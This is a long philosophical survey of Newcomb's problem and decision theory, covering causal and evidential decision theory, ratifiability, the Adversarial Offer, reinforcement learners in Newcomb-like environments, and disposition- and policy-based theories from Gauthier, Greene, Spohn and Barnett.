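CDT may be unable to eliminate instability without significant drawbacks. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow considers a principle that orthodox CDT satisfies. Suppose that the agent's choice has no causal influence on whether E is true, and that A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false. The principle says that A is then at least as rational as B if and only if it is at least as rational on the supposition that E is true. In other words, the agent can ignore the circumstances in which her options tie. Gallow argues that, given some minimal assumptions, this principle leads to instability. A theory without instability would therefore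 have to reject the principle, which is closely related to the dominance reasoning behind two-boxing. Rhys Borchert and Spencer (2024) also argue that solutions to these problems are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which someone has a financial reason to create Paul's difficulty, which might be tolerable if it arose only in strange stories. In the paper's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75 per cent accurate.

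Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25 per cent chance that it contains the $3. He pays $1 for something worth $0.75 on average and loses $0.25. EDT therefore tells him to buy nothing. CDT tells him to buy. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted no purchase, a purchase of the first box and a purchase of the second. Then

P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1,

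so at least one of the boxes has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money. By CDT's calculation, that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to him. He buys it, and as soon as he has paid he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that the predictor never gave her a chance at the million. The buyer has no such excuse, since he could have kept his money by not buying.

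Ratifiability does not prevent the loss, because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he supposes that he buys box 1, she probably foresaw it and filled box 2, so box 2 looks better. If he supposes that he buys box 2, box 1 looks better. If he supposes that he buys nothing, she probably filled both, and he would do well to buy either.

Letting the buyer deliberate to equilibrium does not help either. He would end up with a credence of 1/2 in taking each box and none in declining. If the seller, when wrong, is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two options, he thinks each box has a 0.5625 probability of containing money and expects to gain about $0.69. But his credences only reflect his uncertainty about which box he will choose, and the seller is less uncertain. If she is still right 75 per cent of the time, she still makes $0.25 on average.

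Graded ratifiability gives different answers depending on how one extends it to three options. If the buyer compares each option with its best rival, buying either box scores −1.875 and declining scores −1.625, so he should decline. If he compares the options in pairs, buying a box scores −0.25 against declining, while declining scores −1.625 against buying, so he should buy. Anyone using this measure to defend CDT would need an independent reason to prefer the first extension.

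The buyer does better if he can toss a coin whose result the seller cannot predict. Choosing each box with probability 1/2 is then ratifiable and earns him money. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin, so an agent could follow the theory and still be predictable. The seller can also respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. No option is then ratifiable, because a buyer who expects to toss the coin would rather buy nothing. To avoid this, he would also have to hide the fact that he is randomising.

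The seller can make a profit even if she predicts which box the buyer takes with only 51 per cent accuracy, by putting slightly more than $2 in the box she expects him to leave. Some causal decision theorists say that a rational agent would be unpredictable, but people can often be predicted at least that accurately. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic computer program is completely predictable to anyone who has its source code.

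They also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer chooses whether to buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. He cannot bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy one. Using CDT on Monday, he treats Tuesday's choice like any other uncertain event and values it at −$0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss.

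A causal decision theorist might attribute the problem to the sequence of choices rather than to CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that an agent cannot choose a whole sequence of acts at once, so the sequence is rational if each choice in it is. In Newcomb's problem, CDT already recommends committing to one box before the predictor looks and taking both afterwards, because the agent loses causal control over the opaque box in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent loses no such control between Monday and Tuesday, since the prediction was made on Sunday. They seem right, and the objection doesn't apply to the original offer, which involves only one choice.

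They consider one change to CDT that would save the buyer's money while preserving dominance. The buyer could use several sets of credences instead of one, including a set on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Each box would then seem a bad purchase, so he would decline. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better under every set of credences. This change gives up ordinary expected utility with a single probability for each state. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is at least a counterexample, and ratifiability does not remove it.

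### Learning by trial and error

An agent can also arrive at ratifiable behaviour without using any decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn by trial and error in settings where the outcome depends on the agent's policy (the probability it gives each action in each situation) as well as on the action it takes. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car. If human drivers know that a certain type of car is always careful, some will cut it off, so careful driving has a disadvantage that it would not have if other drivers did not know what to expect.

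The agents in the study are "value-based". They keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Write q_π(a) for the expected reward from action a when the agent's policy is π. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if

π(a) > 0 only when q_π(a) ≥ q_π(b) for every action b.

This is the causal test from the previous section, with the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. They proved that if such an agent's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every situation that the agent visits infinitely often. The theorem requires that the agent choose actions with the highest estimates in the long run, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy. The idea of the proof is that if the limiting policy used an inferior action, accurate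 estimates would eventually show this and the agent would move away from it.

Their version of Newcomb's problem shows the consequence. Let π be the probability of one-boxing. One-boxing pays 10 with probability π and otherwise 0, and two-boxing pays 15 with probability π and otherwise 5. For any fixed policy, two-boxing is better by 5:

q_π(one box) = 10π

q_π(two boxes) = 10π + 5.

The policy earns 5 + 5π on average, so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. A learner that nearly always one-boxes but occasionally experiments finds that two-boxing earns 15 and starts to do it more often. As it does, the predictor fills the box less often and both actions earn less, but two-boxing always earns more than one-boxing. If the learner settles on a policy, it settles on two-boxing, which earns 5. Its experiments play the part of Jeffrey's slips, and the predictor does not foresee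 them.

This depends on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues note that if he forecast the individual action with fixed accuracy, and the agent could not randomise without his knowing, the problem would reduce to an ordinary learning problem. The agent would then learn from its rewards to take one box. The theorem also requires the agent to keep experimenting. Otherwise, the agent need only find the actions it actually takes equally good, and always taking one box meets that weaker condition because it involves only one action.

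If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only such policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An "ε-greedy" learner takes the action it currently rates highest, except for a small probability ε of experimenting, so it can never mix evenly and keeps switching cities. With ε at 0.01, the city it rates highest gives a reward of 10 in only about one round in a hundred, while the even mixture gives an average reward of 5.

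A "softmax" learner gives every action some probability and gradually shifts towards the best one. It does better in a variant where the man gets 5 rather than 0 if Death finds him in Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is then to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In simulations with at least 20,000 runs for each setting, the learner reliably reached this policy if it reduced its experimentation slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action case, the Repellor Problem, where the only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly. A softmax learner that gets close to this policy tends to move away again, and they proved that its policy almost surely does not converge. Paul had a similar problem when he adjusted his credences too quickly, but he could have solved his by adjusting them more slowly.

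They suspect that even a simple game can cause this. In their loss-averse version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner, the favoured move kept changing, and each one stayed favoured for longer than the one before. They conjecture that neither kind of learner settles on a policy here, and that for the ε-greedy learner even the overall proportions of the three moves never settle.

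These results concern agents that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead learn to predict expected reward as a function of its whole policy. This would avoid the problem in principle, but they do not know how practical it would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It presents an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans using the lowest expected reward across a range of possible environments. The cautious buyer similarly judged each box by the credences that made it look worst, but the learner can judge a policy this way instead of a single purchase.

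## Whether acts or dispositions should be assessed

CDT recommends committing to one box before the predictor looks, but taking both afterwards. It therefore recommends acquiring a disposition that leads to an act it counts as irrational. Some philosophers conclude that decision theory should assess dispositions first and count an act as rational if it expresses a good disposition.

Greene (2018) gives the general reason in *Success-First Decision Theories*. False beliefs, weakness and bad luck can keep an agent from getting what she wants, but it would be odd if her rationality did too. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, and one regularly does better, her way of deciding seems more rational, even if the other agent can show that each of her own acts was the best available.

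### Gauthier, McClennen and Fisher

David Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if an agent who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as the choices she would make with any other disposition, and that acting on a rational disposition is therefore rational too. He was mainly interested in bargaining. His "constrained maximiser" keeps an agreement with someone she expects to keep it, even when she could gain by cheating.

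In Newcomb's problem, Gauthier's rule recommends taking one box. The expected returns are the same as EDT's, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but here they measure the causal effects of the agent's disposition. If she had the disposition before the predictor examined her, it helped to cause his prediction.

Greene restates the rule in terms of plans. If following a plan that includes doing A at time t₁ maximises expected utility at some earlier time t₀, the agent should do A at t₁. The rule does not specify t₀. If t₀ is before the prediction, the best plan is to take one box. If it is a minute after the prediction, the money is already in place, so the best plan is to take both, as CDT recommends.

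By 1993 Gauthier had retreated to the rule that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. A committed one-boxer passes this test, since she gets a million dollars instead of a thousand. Someone whose threat has failed does not, because carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Greene counts this as a weakness, because a disposition to carry out threats can benefit an agent when other people can predict it.

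Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), fixes the time by looking at what the agent actually resolved to do. A "resolute chooser" resolves to follow a plan when she sees that it maximises expected utility, and later chooses the act it specifies even if another act then looks better. If she hears about the boxes before the predictor examines her, she resolves to take one and does so. But in the usual version of the problem, she first hears of the prediction when she has to choose, so she has made no resolution and takes both boxes.

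In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's version. He assesses the agent's disposition to choose as of an earlier "critical point", so she need not have resolved anything. On his view, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that does well from that point on, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box. A predictor who worked from a record of the world before her birth is harder to deal with, because she had no dispositions then. Readers disagree about whether the critical point could be that early. Fisher concedes that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer his theory to CDT, but he argues that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

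### The argument from results

Both sides can foresee that one-boxers will usually end up far richer, so one-boxers ask, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* treats the question as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT end up richer on average than people who follow CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. A simpler version of the argument assumes that a rational act is one with the highest average return among people who perform it, which is EDT itself.

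Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor rewards the irrational, then irrational people will be rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), agreed and added that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, because there was no million to take when they chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money comes before the irrational choice and is not caused by it.

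Greene points out that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever theory leads to it, and not irrationality as such. Anyone who calls one-boxing irrational needs a separate reason, such as dominance, and should then accept that rational agents end up poorer.

Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor could do the same to them. He found that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million if and only if he predicts the choice that EDT calls irrational. Write M for the presence of the million. By EDT's calculation, one-boxing is the worse choice exactly when

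P(M | one box) < P(M | two boxes) + 0.001.

If one-boxing is worse, the predictor rewards it, so P(M | one box) is close to 1 and P(M | two boxes) is close to 0, which contradicts the inequality. If two-boxing is worse, he rewards two-boxing, and the probabilities again make the rewarded choice better. If the two choices tie, he never leaves the million, and two-boxing is then better by $1,000. The announcement therefore contradicts itself, and an agent who follows EDT can never be sure, when she chooses, that the million is behind the irrational choice. Two-boxers can consistently dismiss the argument from results and one-boxers can consistently accept it, which Lewis calls a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument does not resolve the debate.

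Lewis's proof applies to the moment of choice and does not protect EDT if both boxes are transparent. An agent who can see the contents learns nothing more about them from her choice, so under EDT she should take both boxes. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left one empty. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe complains that Erica, a one-boxer, simply had more money in front of her, and then reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Wells describes a version in which the agent can look inside for free or pay not to look. If the predictor is 90 per cent reliable, an evidential agent expects $101,000 if she looks, because she will then take both boxes, and $900,000 if she does not, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. Greene concludes that EDT's success in the original problem does not vindicate it, because that success does not generalise.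 An agent disposed to take one box even when she can see into both gets the million without paying to avoid looking.

Wells defends the two-boxer with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Every month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, and Green, who does not, takes both. Blue becomes far richer, but only because of eye color, and gives up $1,000 each month by leaving the other box. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans the agent's brain for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Then one-boxers are rich because they have that property, just as Blue is rich because of eye color. Average wealth is evidence of rationality only when everyone has the same opportunities.

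This works well against EDT, but less well against Gauthier. No disposition to choose would change Green's eyes, so Gauthier's rule also recommends both boxes in Bluecomb. Whether the brain scan is similar depends on what it detects. If it detects something like a gene that produces a taste for one-boxing and is unaffected by how the agent decides, the comparison is fair. If it detects the disposition itself, then her disposition affects her opportunities, and Gauthier can say that this is why it is a good one to have.

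Wells also uses the argument from results against EDT, in a problem where the opportunities are equal. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it, and paying is plainly foolish. A predictor who has forecast her choice then sets a light. He turns it on if the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for nothing, and off if it contains the bill and he expects her to pay the $3,000. Otherwise he tosses another coin to set the light. She may look at the light, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

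Suppose the predictor never errs. The evidential values of her options once she has looked are then:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidential agent who looked would pay for the box whatever she saw, and would lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she spends $2,000 not to look, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box free, and gains $1,000 on average. Better opportunities cannot explain her gain, since the same fair coin determines the box's contents for everyone. A disposition to take the box free does equally well, so the case counts against EDT but not against Gauthier, Fisher or Greene.

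### The robber and the drug

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a case that tests whether an act is rational because it comes from a good disposition. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe that holds his gold. The robber says he will start shooting the man's children one by one unless he has the gold within five minutes, and the police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the father hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can report his car's number. If the father refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

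The father takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee, and the father is less likely to remember the robber's car number.

Parfit holds that the father is rational to take the drug but acts irrationally once he has taken it. If so, a disposition can be worth acquiring even though the acts it produces are irrational. Gauthier's rule implies that the acts are rational, because they express the best disposition the father could get.

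S. A. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, accepts this implication on behalf of a policy-based version of CDT. On this view, the father's acts under the drug are rational because they belong to the course of action with the best expected result. They look irrational only to someone who holds the past fixed, as an ordinary causal decision theorist does. The father still needs the drug, because the robber cannot read his policy and will not believe a promise. Barnett adds that a policy theorist who survived without taking the drug would still not write down the car's number, since letting the robber escape is part of the best plan.

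That last claim is hard to accept even on Barnett's own assumptions. If the robber cannot read the father's policy, he reacts only to the drug. A policy of taking the drug and reporting the number afterwards, if able, would have the same effect on the robber and would help the police catch him. A causal theory of policies therefore seems to recommend this policy. Silence would be part of the best policy only if the robber could predict what the father would do later.

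Parfit admits a small risk that the father will harm his children while drugged. Suppose he pushes one of them down the stairs after the robber has gone. This act also expresses the best disposition he could get, but it saves no one, and it would be strange to call it rational. A policy theorist might answer that the ideal policy is to behave madly only towards the robber. But the father cannot get that policy by taking the drug, and if every act produced by the best available disposition is rational, then so is the push.

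Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes binding oneself from deciding. An agent who binds herself to one box turns her future self into a kind of automaton, which takes one box without deciding to. Schwarz thinks that a rational agent might end up one-boxing in this way but could not rationally decide to. The drugged father seems to have bound himself too, in which case his later acts are neither rational nor irrational choices. This reading fits Parfit's point better than Barnett's, because it lets one praise the preparation without praising everything that follows from it.

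### What the experiment varies

Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who varies the treatment, controls for everything else and measures the effect on the disease. A decision theorist does the same in thought, measuring payoffs, and can vary either the agent's act or her decision theory. According to Greene, the best explanation of why causally minded people disagree about Newcomb's problem is that they vary different things, not that they dispute the formula for expected utility. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes someone who used to ask which decision would have the best payoff at the time, but came to think he should have asked which decision theory would have the best payoff.

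The agent's beliefs define her problem, and it is not obvious how to experiment on beliefs. Greene proposes imagining a situation in which the chances match the agent's credences, called an "experimental resolution", and working out how acts or theories do there on average. Even the familiar claim that one-boxers are richer relies on such a step, since Nozick originally specified only that the agent is very confident in the predictor.

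Greene sets three conditions. The agent's beliefs must be accurate, her ability to calculate must be unlimited, and the payoffs must not depend on which theory she follows except through what it recommends. The last condition excludes a demon who kills everyone who follows CDT. Those deaths would not count against CDT, just as a flu treatment would not be discredited if a poisoner killed every patient who took it. Newcomb's predictor is allowed because he responds to one-boxing, whatever the agent's reason for it.

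| | Best act | Act recommended by the best theory |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| The same with transparent boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Smoking and the gene | Smoke | Smoke |
| Death in Damascus, with an unpredictable coin for sale at $1 | Disputed | Buy the coin |

The smoking case separates Greene's approach from EDT. Neither the agent's choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the gene, so a theory that tells her to abstain deprives her of a pleasure without preventing cancer. In the last row, half of those who buy the coin survive and nearly all of those who don't buy it die, so the best theory recommends buying it. It is less clear that buying is the best act, since travelling to a given city has the same effects with or without the coin, except that the buyer loses a dollar.

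Greene does not think any existing theory passes every test. McClennen's fails when the agent has no warning. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory replaces actual resolutions with the strategy the agent would choose using her initial credences, before she had any evidence. If she evaluates the strategy causally, she has to estimate, without any evidence, the probability that the prediction is still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, she should take both boxes if that probability is below 0.001, but nobody knows what that probability should be.

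Greene's own test also has a limit, because an agent's decision theory cannot have influenced a predictor who did his work before she was born. In that case, an experiment that found one-boxers to be richer would be measuring the effects of whatever produced the agents. Greene calls this the efficacy of an "agent generator" and does not count it as evidence about the agents' rationality.

Schwarz raises a different problem with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon finds out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem, and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, so people who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000, and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Greene's conditions do not seem to exclude this demon, because he too responds to a choice rather than to the name of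 a theory. In any case, Greene suspects that no theory does best in every admissible problem, and calls an act rational if the theory that does best in the problem at hand recommends it. That rule applies to each problem separately, but an agent can have only one disposition about Newcomb's boxes, and its overall value depends on which demons she is likely to meet.

A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons who punish one-boxers are rare. Schwarz answered that this may depend on too simple a view of what people want. People who care about one another, or about their reputations, have ordinary reasons to cooperate, and real situations may resemble Newcomb's problem less often than they seem to.

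### Three separate questions

Critics of FDT and its relatives object that decision theories are about which choices are rational, not about which dispositions are desirable or how to program a machine. On their view, an agent in front of the boxes should ask what it makes sense to do now, even if she would have been better off as a different kind of person. Defenders deny that the rational choice can differ from the choice of the best disposition, so they reply that this objection settles the question by definition. The defenders are right that a definition proves nothing, but the robbery case gives some independent support for distinguishing rational choices from desirable dispositions. The critics also ask why an agent in these comparisons may bind herself by deciding to follow FDT before the prediction, when a causal decision theorist may not bind herself in some other way at the same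 time. If both could bind themselves, both would get the million.

Which act to choose, which disposition to acquire and which agent to build are different questions. Suppose that a predictor reads a machine's design before the machine is switched on, and fills the boxes accordingly. Under CDT, the designer should build a one-boxer if the predictor has not yet read the design. Once the machine is running, it has no reason to turn itself into a one-boxer, because the boxes are already full or empty, and it should take both boxes if it can still choose. Gauthier and Fisher want to derive the answer about acts from the answer about dispositions. Greene would derive it from the best decision theory, but not from the best design, if the prediction came before the agent could have any theory.

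Joyce sees no inconsistency in endorsing two-boxing and also wanting to be the type of person who one-boxes. An agent can have that disposition and still two-box only if the disposition allows exceptions. Someone with a settled tendency to one-box might, through an unforeseeable lapse, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, and it would be odd to call that choice a mistake simply because it was out of character. A deterministic program that one-boxes in a given situation cannot lapse in this way, so its designer cannot give it the good disposition without also making it one-box. This may be why one-boxing seems more natural to people who think about building agents than to people who think about advising them.

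The questions also differ in which cases matter. Barnett points out that someone deciding what to program into a machine can ignore a problem the machine will never face, while a theory of ideal rationality has to cover it. If demons like the one in Newcomb's Revenge are rare, that is a good reason to build one-boxers, but it does not show that taking one box is rational.

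## Causal decision theory applied to the decision or policy

Causal reasoning would favour taking one box if the agent's decision were a cause of the prediction. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that it can be. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he came to find the usual answer to "why ain'cha rich?", that nobody can help it if irrationality is rewarded, "self-pitying". He still accepts CDT, but he separates the act of taking a box from the decision to take it. Although the act comes after the prediction, the decision could come earlier and cause both.

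### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks his case is strongest in a puzzle about intentions. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning. She can keep it whether or not she drinks. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging to lose her fortune if she doesn't drink.

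She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But she can see that by tomorrow afternoon she will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she expects to reason this way tomorrow and not drink, she does not intend tonight to drink. Kavka concludes that she cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. On his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, and she has no reason to drink, though she has excellent reasons to intend to.

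In Spohn's version a scientist offers $10,000 and reads the intention with a "cerebroscope". An ordinary causal graph of the problem has two separate parts:

drinking → illness

scan → reward

Drinking has no effect on the scan, so CDT recommends leaving the toxin alone. This graph omits the intention, though, which is what the scientist is paying for. If the agent puts off her decision until she is facing the glass, the decision comes after the scan and affects only whether she drinks, so she should refuse. If she decides before midnight, the graph is

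decision → drinking → illness

decision → scan → reward.

If she decides to drink, she now gets both the reward and the illness, and if she decides not to, she gets neither. She prefers $10,000 and a day's illness to neither, so by causal reasoning about the decision, she should decide to drink. The next day she empties the glass without further thought.

Spohn uses "decide" in a strong sense, in which someone who has decided intends to keep to the decision and refuses to reconsider it. He argues that, from her own point of view, an agent cannot decide twice about the same act, because if she foresees a second decision, she admits that the first was not a decision. He also thinks that people often decide well before they act. They go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, or choose a holiday many months ahead.

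Kavka could accept all of this and still doubt that the agent can decide to drink. Someone who books a summer holiday in winter usually still has a reason to go when summer comes, but by the next day the agent has no reason to drink the toxin except that she resolved to. Spohn shows that drinking is part of her best course if she can make a decision that will last until then, but not that she can make such a decision just by seeing that it would benefit her. McClennen's resolute chooser can, but only because McClennen assumes that she keeps her resolutions.

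### An arrow from the act to the prediction

Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way:

decision → act → payoff

decision → prediction → payoff

Spohn calls this a reflexive graph, because an agent who uses it is reflecting on what causes her own acts. It has three kinds of variable. Action nodes stand for acts under the agent's direct control. Decision nodes stand for the states of mind that produce those acts, each consisting of beliefs, desires and the decision they lead to. The remaining nodes stand for occurrences, such as the prediction. Each act has exactly one direct cause in the graph, the decision to perform it, but a decision can have other effects besides acts. Spohn says his whole argument depends on decisions being able to have these other effects. This is a modest assumption, since people often reveal their intentions through their expressions and gestures before they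 act.

An ordinary causal decision problem contains no decision nodes. Its acts have no causes within the graph, and the agent assigns them no probabilities, because she is about to choose among them. Spohn therefore has to convert a reflexive graph into an ordinary one, which he does in two steps.

The first step, reduction, removes the decision node and adds arrows to preserve the correlations that node explained. A new arrow joins two variables if the decision lay on a path from one to the other or caused both. An arrow in a reduced graph can therefore represent a common cause that the graph no longer shows. The second step, truncation, deletes every arrow into the act and is the same as Pearl's intervention.

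The direction of the new arrow decides the outcome. Under Spohn's general rule for reduction, an arrow that records a common cause runs from the earlier variable to the later one. In Newcomb's problem it would run from the prediction to the act. Truncation would delete it, and CDT would recommend both boxes as usual. Spohn therefore adopts a special rule for decision nodes, under which the arrow always starts at the act, even if the decision's other effect came first. The converted graph is

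act → prediction → payoff

act → payoff.

Spohn reads the arrow from act to prediction as showing only that the decision caused both. The arrow looks like backward causation, which he rejects as absurd. But the agent can still use it in her calculation, and taking one box then has the higher expected utility.

Spohn defends the special rule by imagining a decision with a side effect that comes after the act. The general rule would draw an arrow from the act to this side effect, and truncation would leave the arrow in place. He sees no reason to treat a side effect differently because it comes earlier. That seems right, but a two-boxer could also treat the two cases alike by deleting both arrows, since the act causes neither side effect. If a gene causes both smoking and later cancer, removing the gene from the graph by reduction leaves an arrow from smoking to cancer, and Spohn agrees that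 nobody should give up smoking because of that arrow. The arrow in Newcomb's problem matters only if the agent controls the common cause, and the rules for redrawing graphs cannot establish that she does.

The method also needs a rule for agents who face several decisions in a row. In 2012, Spohn thought nobody had a satisfactory one. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) proposes a rule on which the agent also assesses how favourable she finds the possible changes in her own beliefs and preferences. Such a rule isn't needed for Newcomb's problem or the toxin puzzle, because each involves one decision and one act.

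### Eells and the cause behind the decision

Ellery Eells had already put the decision into the graph in a 1982 book, and he concluded that the agent should take both boxes. He began from the correlation between act and prediction. Since neither causes the other, some third thing, X, must cause both. X can influence the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and therefore through her decision:

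X → decision → act

X → prediction

Eells assumes that the agent knows her own state of mind when she chooses. Her act then gives her no further evidence about X, and so none about the prediction. Because her self-knowledge screens off the act from the prediction, even EDT recommends taking both boxes. The tickle defence applies the same reasoning to smokers who notice their desire to smoke. Spohn's conversion gives the same answer for this graph, because removing the decision leaves an arrow from X to the act, and truncation deletes that arrow.

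Spohn proposes that X is the decision itself. But he also adopts Eells's assumption about self-knowledge, so the agent gives probability 1 to the decision situation she is actually in. If she is certain what she has decided, her act is no further evidence about the prediction in Spohn's graph either, because the predictor responded to the decision, which she already knows. Screening off then seems to favour taking both boxes again.

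Spohn leaves that certainty, and whatever follows from it, out of the model that guides the agent's choice. The reflexive model includes her beliefs about her own decision, and the converted model includes only what she needs to make it. This is reasonable while she is still deliberating, since she cannot use the result as a premise. It is harder to defend once she has decided on one box. She can then see that taking the other as well would gain her $1,000, which is why one-boxing is not ratifiable. Spohn has to rely on his strong sense of "decide", in which an agent who has really decided does not reconsider.

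### Committed without having reflected

In Newcomb's problem the agent usually first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, so it is unclear how she could have decided before the prediction was made. Spohn answers that she was committed to taking one box all along, and that deliberating only reveals this commitment to her. He concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. In its defence, he notes that most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa, though many have never considered the question. He also thinks that people who reflect on what to do often find they had already made up their minds.

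The comparison makes it plausible that the agent had a settled disposition to take one box, which a good predictor could have detected. But in the toxin puzzle, deciding included refusing to reconsider, and nobody can refuse to reconsider a question she has never considered. If deliberation only reveals an existing commitment, it leaves her very little to decide. Jeffrey made the same complaint about the smoker who is finding out what his genes have committed him to rather than deciding.

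Spohn says that the agent is committed to one box "simply by being rational", which assumes that one-boxing is rational. If two-boxing is rational, a rational agent has been committed to both boxes all along, and the predictor has noticed that. An early commitment therefore doesn't support either choice by itself, and it supports one-boxing only if the agent may evaluate it as though it were still open when she faces the boxes.

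Spohn's later project on reflexive decision theory at the University of Konstanz treats when an agent decides as something she can also choose. This fits the toxin puzzle, where she has until midnight to decide. It helps less with Newcomb's problem, because she cannot choose to decide early about boxes she has not heard of.

### Intervening on the policy

S. A. Barnett proposes a theory that does not need an earlier decision. Policy-based CDT uses the earlier graph of Newcomb's problem, with the agent's policy in the place of her predisposition, so the policy causes both the act and the prediction. Ordinary CDT intervenes on the act. Policy-based CDT intervenes on the policy and works out everything that follows causally from it. Let D be the decision problem, and let π(D, a) be the policy of being the kind of agent who takes act a in D. The value of a is then

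U(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = π(D, a))) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The agent is also certain that she will act on her policy, so

P(act = a | policy = π(D, a)) = 1.

Suppose the predictor detects either policy correctly with probability 0.99. Intervening to give the agent a one-boxing policy makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and intervening to give her a two-boxing policy makes it 0.01. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but here, as with Gauthier's rule, they measure causal effects. The extra $1,000 for taking both boxes when the predictor expected one-boxing never determines which policy is better, because the formula does not compare two acts under the same policy. An agent with a one-boxing policy takes one box with probability 1, so the theory does not allow for the slips that Jeffrey needed for his test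 of ratifiability.

Barnett suspects that this theory is equivalent to Spohn's, though the two might differ over whether an agent should ignore some of her observations. The policy version is easier to apply because each value of the policy node specifies what the agent would do. Each value of Spohn's decision node is an entire decision situation, and Spohn gives few details of the situations other than the actual one.

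Barnett argues that agents can choose their policies, against the possible objection that they merely have them. For Barnett, a policy is only a set of pairs, each matching a decision problem with an act, so an agent who can choose the act can choose the pair. On this view, choosing one box also means choosing to have been the kind of agent who takes one box.

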